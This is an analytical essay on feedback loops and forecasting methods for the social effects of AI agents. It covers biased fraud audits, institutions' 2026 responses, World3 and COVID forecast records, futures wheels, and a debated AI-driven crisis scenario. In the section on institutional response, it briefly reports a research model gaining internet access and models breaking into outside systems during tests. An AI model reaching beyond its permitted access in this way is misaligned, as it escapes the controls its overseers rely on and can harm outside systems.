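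A biased choice of where to look can produce data that seem to justify the bias. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent in each of two neighbourhoods. An agency can check 1,000 claims a year, and because of an early "high risk" label it checks 600 in the first neighbourhood and 400 in the second. It finds 30 frauds in the first and 20 in the second. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to the frauds it found, the split will again be 600 and 400, and the label will seem correct every year. The bias neither grows nor fades because the loop gain is exactly 1.

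If the agency concentrates its checks more heavily on the neighbourhood where it found more fraud, the bias grows. Allocating checks in proportion to the square of the number of frauds found gives the first neighbourhood 69% of checks in the second year, 84% in the third and 96% in the fourth. The agency could avoid both outcomes by dividing frauds found by checks made, which gives a fraud rate of 5% in each neighbourhood. It could also check a random sample of all claims. Neither remedy requires a better AI model, but the agency has to record where it looked as well as what it found.

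The scenario also includes a contest between citizens' agents and the state's. Citizens' agents learn to phrase requests or withhold details to avoid a bad score, and the state's agents start treating this as suspicious. Wealthier people can keep their agents away from sensitive data, but people who depend on benefits have to hand it over, so the contest could widen the original difference between the groups.

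### How quickly institutions corrected themselves in 2026

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback only makes matters worse in accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues. People in these accounts lose their influence without serious opposition, whereas Jedlička expects social conflict, political movements and sudden changes of attitude. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes and protests and argue that AI would weaken them. But they don't estimate how fast people would respond. Public reactions can also be reinforcing rather than balancing, as in Jedlička's example of a bank run, where customers' fear that a bank will fail makes it fail.

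The events of 2026 offer some evidence on speed. We can also ask whether a response to them changed the loop or only treated a symptom. A response changes a loop if it lastingly weakens one of the links or adds a balancing loop.

OpenAI responded fastest. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The delay may have been only days, since OpenAI was reacting to its own model, or just over seven weeks counting from July 30, when Anthropic first disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

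The 11-day pause changed little, but some measures that accompanied it remain. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which shortens the delay in a balancing loop. These measures make a model in training less likely to cause harm outside the company, but they don't reduce the competitive pressure to build such models quickly or affect what agents do to jobs and institutions after release.

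The American government took longer. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nine weeks later, on September 29, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. This deadline is five months after the letter, though other events also added to public concern in between.

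Audits could reveal problems sooner, but these commitments don't oblige a company to slow down when an auditor finds one, and they have not yet changed any feedback loop. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

On November 3, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The delay between complaints and votes is harder to estimate because complaints built up at different times in different towns. Organising a ballot measure usually takes months, and a town that misses one general election may wait two years for the next, so the delay is very roughly six months to two years.

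These votes form a balancing loop in which more data centres bring more opposition, which leads to fewer data centres. A measure that blocks construction changes that loop. But a company can build in another town, and the voters were mostly reacting to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A data centre that used little water and paid for its own power might meet less resistance, regardless of how the AI agents it ran affected employment.

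The table adds the tribunal and curl for comparison. VGSO's *Key changes to Fair Work Act and Fair Work Commission procedures* (2026) gives July 6 as the date the Australian law took effect.

| Response | Signal used as the starting point | Estimated delay | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | Its own model's internet access, or Anthropic's first disclosure | Days to 7 weeks | Temporary, but some new controls last |
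| US companies agree to audits | AI employees' open letter | 9 weeks to sign, 5 months to hire auditors | None yet |
| curl ends its payments | Stenberg's public complaint in May 2025 | 9 months | Removes a reward for junk reports |
| Voters oppose data centres | Local complaints | 6 months to 2 years | Limits building in some places |
| Australia changes its law | Jump in claims in the year to June 2024 | 2 years | Mainly speeds up processing |

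Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the problem grows. In the two years before Australia changed its law, the Commission's yearly caseload grew by about another 31%. Use of AI agents can grow much faster, so even the nine weeks between the employees' letter and the signing of the commitments may be a long delay.

Most of these responses also followed something easy to see, such as a security incident, a flood of claims or a higher electricity bill. A gradual loss of skill or a biased risk score may produce no such event. Institutions could prepare by deciding in advance what to measure and how to respond. For example, a tribunal might decide that if claims rise by 20% in a year, it will immediately interview a sample of applicants and test changes to its forms. That would save the months it now spends deciding whether the rise is real and what to do.

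## How well system dynamics models have forecast

AI agents are too new for anyone to check a forecast of their effects on society over ten or twenty years. But system dynamicists have forecast other subjects since the 1970s, and some of those forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

### World3 and its scenarios

A team at MIT built the World3 model for the Club of Rome, an international think tank, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model treats the world as a single region and simulates it from 1900 to 2100.

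Two reinforcing loops make the simulated world grow. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories and machines produce more goods, including new factories and machines.

Balancing loops eventually stop this growth. In one of them, industry uses up non-renewable resources such as oil, and the remaining ones are harder to extract. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, but 60% when only a quarter remain. This leaves less capital for everything else, so food production, health services and investment decline, and then so does the population. In another balancing loop, pollution builds up until it shortens lives and reduces harvests.

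The modellers ran World3 with different assumptions. Later studies concentrate on four of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past relationships continue | Collapse as resources run short |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Ample resources and very rapid technical progress | Late collapse (1972 version) or moderate decline (2004 version) |
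| Stabilised world | New technology, smaller families and limits on industrial growth | No collapse |

### Three comparisons with data

Turner compared three of the original scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000, which the modellers could not have used for calibration. The table shows how far each scenario was from the data in 2000.

| | Business as usual | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
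|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The business-as-usual scenario fits best overall. Turner considers this substantial but incomplete confirmation that the world economy is heading for the collapse in that scenario.

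The evidence is weaker than it looks. The other two scenarios assume changes that never happened on that scale, such as recycling 75% of materials or limiting families to two children, so they would have failed to match the data even if World3 were a perfect model. The business-as-usual scenario also got the population right partly by luck, because it overestimated both births and deaths and the two errors cancelled out.

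The biggest problem is that the comparison mainly tested the loops that make the economy grow, because those responsible for the collapse had hardly started to act by 2000. Turner estimates that 76% to 91% of non-renewable resources remained, well above the level at which extraction starts to need much more capital. Pollution was about 2.7 times its 1970 level, but in the model it has to reach 40 times that level to shorten lives by 10%.

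Gaya Herrington (then Branderhorst) extended the comparison to 2019 in her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020). She used ten variables and all four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model, which the modellers had last recalibrated to data up to about 1990. All four scenarios came close to the data on most variables. Population, for example, was 5% or 6% too low in three scenarios and 11% too low in the stabilised world. Counting ties, the comprehensive technology scenario fit best on seven variables, business as usual 2 on six, business as usual on four and the stabilised world on three. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington wrote that she could not name another model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead.

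However, the four scenarios lead to very different futures, so data that fit all of them can't show which future to expect. Herrington notes that several variables diverge significantly between the scenarios only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

A variable can be at a similar level in a scenario and in the data but moving in opposite directions. Branderhorst's thesis compares how fast each variable was changing. Food per person was already falling in all four scenarios but rising in the data. The ecological footprint, a measure of humanity's demands on nature, was changing roughly 3.5 to 10 times as fast in the scenarios as in the data. The main conclusion drawn from World3 is that growth will turn into decline, so these differences matter more than whether a level is within 20% of the data.

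Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer search to find numbers that would make World3 fit better. They could change 35 of the model's parameters, and they measured the fit on eight variables, mostly over 50 years, with this formula:

normalised error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

The search reduced the weighted average error from 0.33 to 0.27. Most variables then peaked higher and a few years later than in the business-as-usual scenario, and pollution peaked about 50 years later. The model still produced a collapse, starting between 2024 and 2030.

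Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to an impossible 102%. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, which suggests that the starting value was wrong. When Nebel and colleagues started the search from different values, they got different parameters but similar errors. They warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while the world is still growing.

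The studies also disagree about which scenario fits best. With the search's starting values, business as usual has a slightly smaller error than business as usual 2 (0.33 against 0.35), but Herrington ranked them in the opposite order.

### Comparison with simple trends

None of these three studies checked whether World3 did better than extending past trends. Population provides a simple test, since it was about 3.02 billion in 1960 and 3.70 billion in 1970. Continuing at the same percentage growth rate gives 6.8 billion for 2000, while adding the same number of people each decade gives 5.7 billion. The actual population was about 6.15 billion, so the first forecast is 11% too high and the second is 7% too low, while World3's error rounds to zero. World3 did better because its birth rate falls as services improve, although the cancelling errors also helped.

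World3 does less well on food. Nebel and colleagues measured the normalised error in its yearly percentage changes in food per person. The error was 1.06 for the business-as-usual scenario and 1.11 for the recalibrated model. Neither was clearly better than forecasting no change, which would have an error of at least 1.

The years since 2020 should be the most informative because the scenarios now diverge. But Nebel and colleagues' data end around 2022 and include the pandemic, a short-term shock that World3 can't reproduce. They point out that the UN's Human Development Index started to fall in 2019, which could be an early sign of decline or just an effect of the pandemic. According to the Club of Rome, greenhouse gas emissions were still growing in 2025. That isn't a sign of the industrial decline that the recalibrated model projects for about this time, but emissions are only one variable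 and can grow for a while after other things have started to go wrong.

### Nordhaus's criticism and the modellers' reply

In a 1973 article, the economist William Nordhaus made the best-known criticism, complaining that none of the relationships in Forrester's earlier model of the world came from real data or empirical studies. Forrester and two colleagues replied that they had used data to set the model's numbers, though without fitting the equations statistically. They also said that Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and neglected the feedback between them. This reply is only partly convincing. Feedback can make an equation behave differently inside a model than it does alone, but it will also carry the error from a wrong equation to the rest of the model.

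Other economists objected that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Branderhorst replies that growth still ends in the scenarios that assume very rapid innovation or far more resources. She adds that prices often fail to reflect the costs of pollution, and that governments even subsidise fossil fuels. But the scenarios with rapid innovation set the amount of innovation in advance, and don't include a loop in which scarcity causes more of it.

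The modellers' main defence is that they offered scenarios, not forecasts. Their book calls its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", meant to show general tendencies rather than exact values. This is a good answer to the common claim that they predicted a collapse by 2000, since the economy is still growing in that year in every scenario. But it also rules out citing a match with the data as evidence for the model, since a mismatch wouldn't count against it. It would be fairer to treat each scenario as a conditional forecast and test it only if its assumptions came true.

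System dynamicists disagree about how much a match with past data proves. *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics* (Featherston and Doolan) reports that some consultants consider it the most important test, while others in the field consider it one of the weakest. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) argues that a model has to pass this test, but that passing proves little. It also cites Forrester's result that, even with a perfect model of a social system, random events make it impossible to predict exact values more than about a quarter of a cycle ahead, which is about one year for a four-year business cycle.

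### Three models tested on later data

In *Prediction*, the system dynamicist Wakeland checks three of his own models against data he had not used to build them. The models cover a Pacific yellowtail rockfish fishery, pressure inside the skulls of children with brain injuries, and prescription opioid abuse in the United States. The table compares each model's average error on the data used to fit it with its error on later data.

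| Model | Variable | Error when fitted | Error when forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Spawning fish | 19% | 14% |
| Fishery | Permitted catch | 24% | 51% |
| Fishery | Actual catch | 27% | 601% |
| Brain pressure | Pressure later in the same session | 1.9 mmHg | 4.0 mmHg |
| Brain pressure | Pressure in another session | 1.9 mmHg | 6.7 mmHg |
| Opioids | New users per year | 10% | 7% |
| Opioids | Total users | 9% | 14% |
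| Opioids | Overdose deaths | 22% | 3% |

The fishery model forecast the fish population more accurately than it forecast regulators' decisions. Regulators cut back fishing for yellowtail rockfish because boats caught two endangered species along with it, and the model didn't include those species. Regulators may also have been more cautious than the model assumed. The model's rules would have allowed a catch of 18% of mature fish for a stock of that size, but a precautionary limit would have been 12%. That difference alone is enough to explain the 51% error in the permitted catch.

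Wakeland and his colleagues hoped to use the brain-pressure model to test treatments on a simulated patient before trying them on the real one. They fitted ten parameters to each child's response to small changes, such as raising the head of the bed. But the same child could respond in opposite ways to the same change on different occasions. The forecasts were less accurate than if the team had known each session's average pressure and always guessed that. They gave up on using the model to guide treatment.

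The opioid forecasts have small errors but miss the most important change. The numbers of new and total users started to fall in reality but not in the model. Wakeland thinks this might be acceptable because the forecast assumed unchanged policies, but a new version of OxyContin was harder to abuse, and nearly every state set up a system to monitor prescriptions. The forecast is therefore useful as an estimate of what might have happened without these changes, but anyone who used it to plan treatment centres would have expected too many users.

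These are only three cases, all led by one researcher, so we can't tell from them how often system dynamics forecasts fail. But they show that a close fit to past data is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. The model of overdose deaths fitted less closely than the model of total users, yet its forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasting a chemical price

Kapmeier and Voigt, in *Pushing the Limits*, describe a project for a petrochemical company that wanted to forecast the price of a raw material one month ahead. At least six other consultants had failed to beat the company's own experts. The new team interviewed these experts, drew the feedback loops between prices, stocks and production, and built a model that reproduced much of nine years of price history.

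The model still failed as a forecasting tool because the price depended mostly on the cost of another raw material, which depended on oil. To forecast the price, the team would have had to model the world oil market.

With the client about to end the project, the team tried a simpler idea. Buyers who expect a higher price next month buy more now, which pushes the price up, so the experts' forecasts might be partly self-fulfilling. The final model contained no significant feedback loops and estimated traders' expectations from recent prices and news of factory closures.

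This model met the client's accuracy target in 21 of 24 past months and predicted the direction of the price correctly in all but two. But the team had used all 24 months to choose and calibrate the model's influences, of which there were about seven, so good results were likely even if some of them matched the price only by chance. A six-month trial with real forecasts was a better test. One forecast failed because someone had entered the wrong data, and later the model missed a change in the world economy. The client was still pleased and adopted the model. Kapmeier and Voigt conclude that system dynamics can help with short-term forecasts. However, the success is better evidence for its way of gathering knowledge from experts than for simulating feedback.

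### Forrester's national model and the long wave

Forrester also led a project to model the American economy. In *The System Dynamics National Model* (1989), he reports that it had succeeded beyond the team's original expectations. Without outside data to drive it, the model produced growth, inflation, business cycles and a "long wave", a cycle of boom and depression lasting about 50 to 70 years.

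The Systems Thinker's *The Economy* links the long wave to the depressions of the 1830s, 1890s and 1930s. Three depressions are very little evidence for a cycle, and other explanations fit them too. *An Integrated Theory of the Economic Long Wave* mentions rival theories based on innovation, labour, scarce resources and class struggle. A model that produces a long wave shows only that feedback could cause one.

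The forecast is also too loose to test. If depressions come 50 to 70 years apart, the one after the 1930s could have started at almost any time from 1980 to 2009, a period in which the United States had five recessions. In *A Historical Fit of a Model of the US Long Wave*, Ryzhenkov (2002) used another system dynamics model and identified the American downturn of 2001 as the start of a long-wave recession, but that downturn lasted only eight months. A supporter of the theory could still point to the much deeper recession that began in late 2007, but a deep recession in 1990 would also have fit the forecast. Forrester's own rule was that exact values can't be predicted more than about a quarter of a cycle ahead, which is about 12 to 18 years for a wave of this length.

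### COVID-19 and people's response to deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a far larger test. Research groups sent weekly forecasts to a public collection run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so they could not quietly drop the bad ones afterwards. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) analysed 490,210 of these forecasts from 61 models. They were made between April 2020 and March 2021 and predicted weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead.

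About half of the groups that took part used models with stocks of people who were susceptible, infected and so on. These models are closely related to system dynamics models. Most of the other groups fitted curves to past data or used machine learning. The benchmark forecast was that deaths would stay at their latest level.

Errors grew by about 8% for each extra week ahead. Curve-fitting models and averages of several models generally beat stock-based models up to four or five weeks ahead, but stock-based models generally did better beyond that. The best models at both ranges were a group of stock-based ones whose developers reset the stocks to match the latest data before each forecast, so earlier errors didn't carry over. Only 9% of models were reset this way, and their developers may have been more skilled in other ways too.

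Many early models left out a balancing loop: when deaths rise, people stay at home and governments close schools, which slows the spread. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an epidemic starts with 10 deaths a week, and weekly deaths double when nobody responds. With a response, they follow this rule:

next week's deaths = 2 × this week's deaths / (1 + this week's deaths / 1,000)

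| After | Weekly deaths without a response | With a response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 40 | 39 |
| 4 weeks | 160 | 139 |
| 8 weeks | 2,560 | 721 |
| 10 weeks | 10,240 | 912 |

No one could tell from the first two weeks of data whether the loop exists. By week 10, a model without it is too high by a factor of 11. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that many real forecasts from transmission-based models also greatly overestimated the epidemic, probably because people and governments reacted to it.

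To test the idea, Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model with four stocks, in which transmission falls as people perceive a greater risk of death and recovers as they relax. It gave useful forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead and was about as accurate as the best models in the collection. They conclude that including people's response was key to its long-range accuracy. This is the best evidence that adding a feedback loop can improve a forecast. However, the test was retrospective: the researchers chose the model's features after seeing which ones had worked in the same pandemic. The test also ended before new variants and mass vaccination changed the pandemic's course.

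*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026) supports the same loop with data from the first wave in 20 American locations. Models that included people's response matched the slow decline in deaths after the peak, while in the standard model deaths fell too fast. This comparison measures fit to past data, not forecast accuracy.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that even good individual models did not beat a simple baseline in every location, but a combination of many models did.

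### Causes of failure and their importance for AI agents

Models often leave out loops that are too slow to matter in the short term. In *Time-Related Sources of Model Failure*, Forrest advises modellers to look for any loop that takes no longer than the forecast period. A fifteen-year model of a firm's AI agents would need to include the training of new experts, which a one-year model could leave out. Modellers can often find such loops by asking people outside the firm, so this problem is no worse for agents than for other subjects.

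New loops that appear during the forecast period are harder to handle. Forrest gives the example of the Stanley brothers, who sold fast steam cars and kept the price high. That left many people wanting a car they couldn't afford, and Henry Ford sold them a cheaper one with a petrol engine. A model of the steam-car market would not have included Ford. With AI agents, new loops appear quickly. A model of reviewers overwhelmed by approval requests might have been accurate until Anthropic made automated checking the default in Claude Code, which removed most of the requests.

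Agents' abilities also change during the period a forecast covers. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* suggests that holding an epidemic model's parameters constant is roughly valid for one week, but not for four or more. For agents, the equivalent period may be months. Suppose one modeller assumes that agents' fault rate halves every six months and another assumes that it halves every year. After two years, the first expects a sixteenth of the original rate and the second expects a quarter, a fourfold difference before any feedback loop has had an effect.

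The same difficulty caused the feedback model of chemical prices to fail. Its loops were plausible, but the main influence on prices came from outside the model, and nobody could forecast it. A modeller can try to include AI progress in the model, for example by letting revenue from agents pay for research, but this adds more links of uncertain strength, and a breakthrough could still invalidate them. Of all the causes of failure, changing abilities and new loops are probably the most serious for AI agents, because more historical data can't fix them.

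Several model structures can fit the same data, as the four World3 scenarios did for decades. The problem is worse for agents because there are only a few years of data on them and most of the trends rise smoothly. Modellers could reduce it by measuring individual links separately, for example in experiments on how carefully people check an agent's work.

Delays are hard to estimate by fitting a model to data. The search through World3's parameters lengthened the pollution delay by almost a century but reduced the error only slightly. Some delays that matter for agents are easier to estimate, such as the length of a doctor's training or the time a parliament takes to pass a law. Others, such as how long unused skills last, remain very uncertain.

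A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Buyers of chemicals who believe that a price will rise help to make it rise, while people who believe a forecast of mass deaths may prevent those deaths by staying at home. A forecast of mass automation by AI agents could likewise speed up automation by persuading firms to automate before their rivals, or slow it by persuading governments to tax it. A modeller can include a known response, but a surprising forecast may provoke one that nobody has seen before.

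The published record probably makes system dynamics look better than it is. Featherston and Doolan note that many poor applications never appear in print, partly because journals reject them. Supporters of a model with several scenarios can also point to whichever one fits the outcome best. Modellers of AI agents could avoid both problems by publishing dated forecasts in one place, alongside a simple benchmark, before anyone knows the outcome, as the COVID-19 groups did.

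## Tracing consequences without a simulation

Most people who want to anticipate the effects of AI agents use consequence chaining instead of building a model. They write down an effect, then its effects, then the effects of those, which takes an afternoon rather than months. A scenario from February 2026 that used the same kind of reasoning alarmed investors. It was written as a story with dates, some of which have now passed.

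### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 and describes the method in *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021). A group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what necessarily goes with it. The leader writes each answer at the end of a short spoke. The group then ignores the original trend and asks for the most likely consequences of each answer, which form a second ring. The group adds rings until the picture is useful, then removes whatever looks unrealistic.

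Suppose the trend is that people's AI agents cancel unused subscriptions and look for cheaper insurance every year. Two of the spokes might continue like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers lose customers at every renewal | They stop offering discounts to new customers | Switching saves less, so fewer people use agents for it |
| Firms receive far more cancellations | They make cancelling slower and more tedious | People who used to cancel things themselves get an agent |

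Both entries in the last column lead back to the middle of the wheel, so the group has found two feedback loops, a balancing one through insurance discounts and a reinforcing one through tedious cancellations. Glenn considers finding such loops a strength of the method, gives road building as an example, and suggests using them as a starting point for a formal model. But the wheel doesn't show which loop is stronger. Glenn concedes that it can obscure how likely each consequence is and when it would happen, and that a group may mistake a correlation for a cause.

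Some groups write down a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. This "rule of unanimity" keeps out wild speculation, but it also keeps out many of the overlooked effects that the exercise is meant to find. For example, the only participant who can foresee what will happen in an insurer's renewals department may be the one who has worked there. If each of eight people independently has a 90% chance of accepting a true but surprising consequence, the group will record only 43% of such consequences (0.9⁸).

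### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, adds the probabilities that a futures wheel leaves out. Experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, then estimate how much each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other one.

Take two invented events. By the end of 2027, a large insurer lets agents reject claims without human review (40% likely). By the end of 2029, parliament requires a person to sign every rejection (30% likely). The experts think that the insurer's decision would cause a scandal and raise the chance of the law to 50%. Those three numbers fix a fourth:

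chance of the law without the insurer's decision = (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50) / 0.60 ≈ 0.17

If the experts find 17% too low, at least one of their other estimates must be wrong. An expert who accepts the 40% and the 30% can't also believe that the insurer's decision would make the law 90% likely, because the highest consistent figure is 75% (0.30/0.40). Much of the method's value comes from exposing contradictions like this. The group can also calculate the effects of a change. If new guidance from a regulator raised the chance of the insurer's decision to 70%, the chance of the law would rise to 40%.

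With a longer list, a computer goes through the events in random order, decides by chance whether each one happens, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. Ten events need 90 estimates of how one affects another, and experts will have data for few of them. In the usual form of the method, each event happens at most once. So a group could list "layoffs surge" and "spending slumps" and let each raise the other's probability, but the result wouldn't show the loop's gain.

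### Multiplying the links

A chain of consequences can be unlikely even when each link is likely. If each of five links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Chance of each link | 3 links | 5 links | 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 2% |

This gives the probability of one chain. The outcome at its end may be more likely, because other causes could also produce it. If an independent cause has a 20% chance of producing the same outcome, the outcome's total probability rises from 33% to 46%.

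The links may also share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly, and each link has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each link still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all five hold is 44%, because if the first links hold, progress is probably fast, which makes the later links more likely to hold too.

A critic can abuse this arithmetic to make any forecast look absurd by splitting it into more steps. Splitting an 80% link into two steps shouldn't change its overall probability, so each step should get about 89%. If the critic gives each step 80% because that sounds generous, the link's probability drops to 64%.

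People usually find a detailed chain of events more convincing than a bare claim, even though each added detail is one more thing that could fail to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine.

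### How earlier forecasts turned out

Glenn's account of the futures wheel's strengths and weaknesses gives no accuracy rate, and nobody seems to have scored a large collection of wheels against later events. Studies of newer tools have the same gap. In *AHA!* (2023), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked crowd workers and a language model to complete short descriptions of AI systems going wrong, then examined 4,113 resulting harms across five uses of AI. People and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. The researchers also asked nine professionals whether the tool would be useful, but didn't test which harms later occurred.

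Variety is useful, but a long enough list will contain some correct items by luck, so a fair score would count false alarms as well as omissions. Suppose a model lists 100 possible harms of a new agent, and over five years 20 serious harms occur, ten of them on the list. The list included half of the serious harms, but 90% of its warnings were false. Its usefulness depends on how much work it takes to investigate each warning.

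Forecasts about older technologies can be checked over a longer period. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early forecasts of the telephone's social effects with what followed. Some were very good. In 1878, when telephones mostly linked two fixed places, Alexander Graham Bell described private houses, shops and factories connected by wires through a central office. Pool found that the best forecasters understood both the technology and its market. Bell's forecast was also partly a plan, since he was trying to raise money to build the system.

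A chain of correct links can still mislead, as the telephone's effect on cities shows. In 1908 the engineer John Carty argued that telephones had made skyscrapers possible, because without them the lifts needed for messengers would have left little room for offices. But telephones also let firms move their factories and staff away from the centre. Pool concluded that the telephone had helped cities grow both upwards and outwards. Someone drawing a futures wheel in 1880 could have found both chains and still not known which would matter more in 1950. AI agents may also have opposing effects, for example by helping small firms do without lawyers while sending courts more claims.

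A study like Pool's also relies on forecasts that survived in print, which are probably more striking than average, so it is better evidence of what good forecasters have in common than of how often chaining consequences works.

### From layoffs to mortgages

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo written in June 2028 about an economic crisis that AI agents have caused. Its authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction". It links layoffs to mortgages in five stages:

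| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Firms replace office workers with agents, profits rise, and firms buy more AI with the savings |
| Late 2026 | Software suppliers that charge per user lose revenue as their customers cut staff, so they cut staff too |
| First half of 2027 | Former professionals take badly paid jobs, those still employed save more, and a recession begins |
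| Second half of 2027 | Software companies default on private loans, life insurers turn out to hold much of this debt, and shares crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, house prices in San Francisco are down 11% in a year, and borrowers with excellent credit records start to miss payments |

The mortgage crisis is still only a fear when the memo ends. The memo places it in the second half of 2028 if things continue to get worse. The reasoning is that a lender assumes a borrower will keep roughly the same income for up to thirty years. In the scenario, the loans were good when banks made them, unlike many of the loans in 2008, but the borrowers' professions then lost their value. These households keep paying the mortgage for as long as they can by using up savings and cutting all other spending, which hurts other businesses long before any bank reports a loss.

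Not every stage is necessary, since well-paid borrowers could default even if the life insurers stayed sound. Suppose the first three stages and the crash in private loans each have an 80% chance. If widespread mortgage defaults are 80% likely after such a crash and 50% likely without one, their overall probability is 38%, compared with 33% if the crash were necessary. The story also includes many details that aren't links in the chain, such as invented headlines with exact figures (487,000 new unemployment claims in a week) and a friend who goes from a $180,000 job at Salesforce to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. These details make the scenario easier to believe but no more probable, and almost all of them would be wrong even if the main argument were right.

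### "No natural brake"

The scenario centers on "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In system dynamics terms, this is a reinforcing loop, and saying it has no brake amounts to claiming that its gain is at least 1.

The scenario quantifies only part of this loop, with a 2% fall in white-collar employment reducing discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without) by 3% to 4%. For the gain to reach 1, that drop in spending would have to make firms cut another 2% of their white-collar jobs. The scenario doesn't include an estimate of this response, and researchers who have built formal models of the demand loop disagree even about its direction.

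The spending figure is also high. In the scenario, white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending. If 2% of them, with average spending habits, stopped such spending completely, the total would fall by 1.5%. The rest of the drop would have to come from job losses among the very highest earners and from colleagues who save more out of fear. CitriniResearch mentions both, but the extra saving is among the hardest parts of the scenario to predict.

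The scenario also merges the loop through consumer demand with a second loop, in which firms spend their payroll savings on better AI, which lets them cut more staff. That second loop could run even while consumers were spending freely. According to the scenario, "every dollar saved on headcount flowed into AI capability". But in its own example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so only half of the saving goes to AI. The other $15 million is left for profits or lower prices, and either could support spending elsewhere.

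### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), which identifies several brakes. One is the cost of computing power. If firms automate quickly, demand for computing rises and pushes up its price until, at some point, employing a person is cheaper again.

This is a real balancing loop, but its strength depends on the initial cost gap between the agent and the employee. In the scenario, an agent does the work of that $180,000 employee for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the employee became cheaper. If the agent cost $90,000 a year, its price would only have to double. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow automation without making it unprofitable, by limiting how many agents firms can run.

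Other brakes act on spending. Besides lower prices, Flight mentions profits, which the owners of firms spend, invest or pay in tax. He accepts that owners spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, but notes that the share isn't zero. He also expects democracies to respond with regulation and public money. CitriniResearch doesn't rule out a response, but in its scenario politicians are still arguing over proposals in mid-2028. Here Flight and CitriniResearch disagree mainly about how long governments would take to act.

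Flight's accounting objection is less decisive than it sounds. The scenario introduces the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Flight replies that any output counted in GDP has a matching item of demand, whether consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so output can't rise while total demand collapses. This is a good argument against the term but not against the scenario, in which GDP itself starts to shrink in 2027. Workers could also lose out even if total demand held up, because data centres could make up a growing share of it and households a shrinking one.

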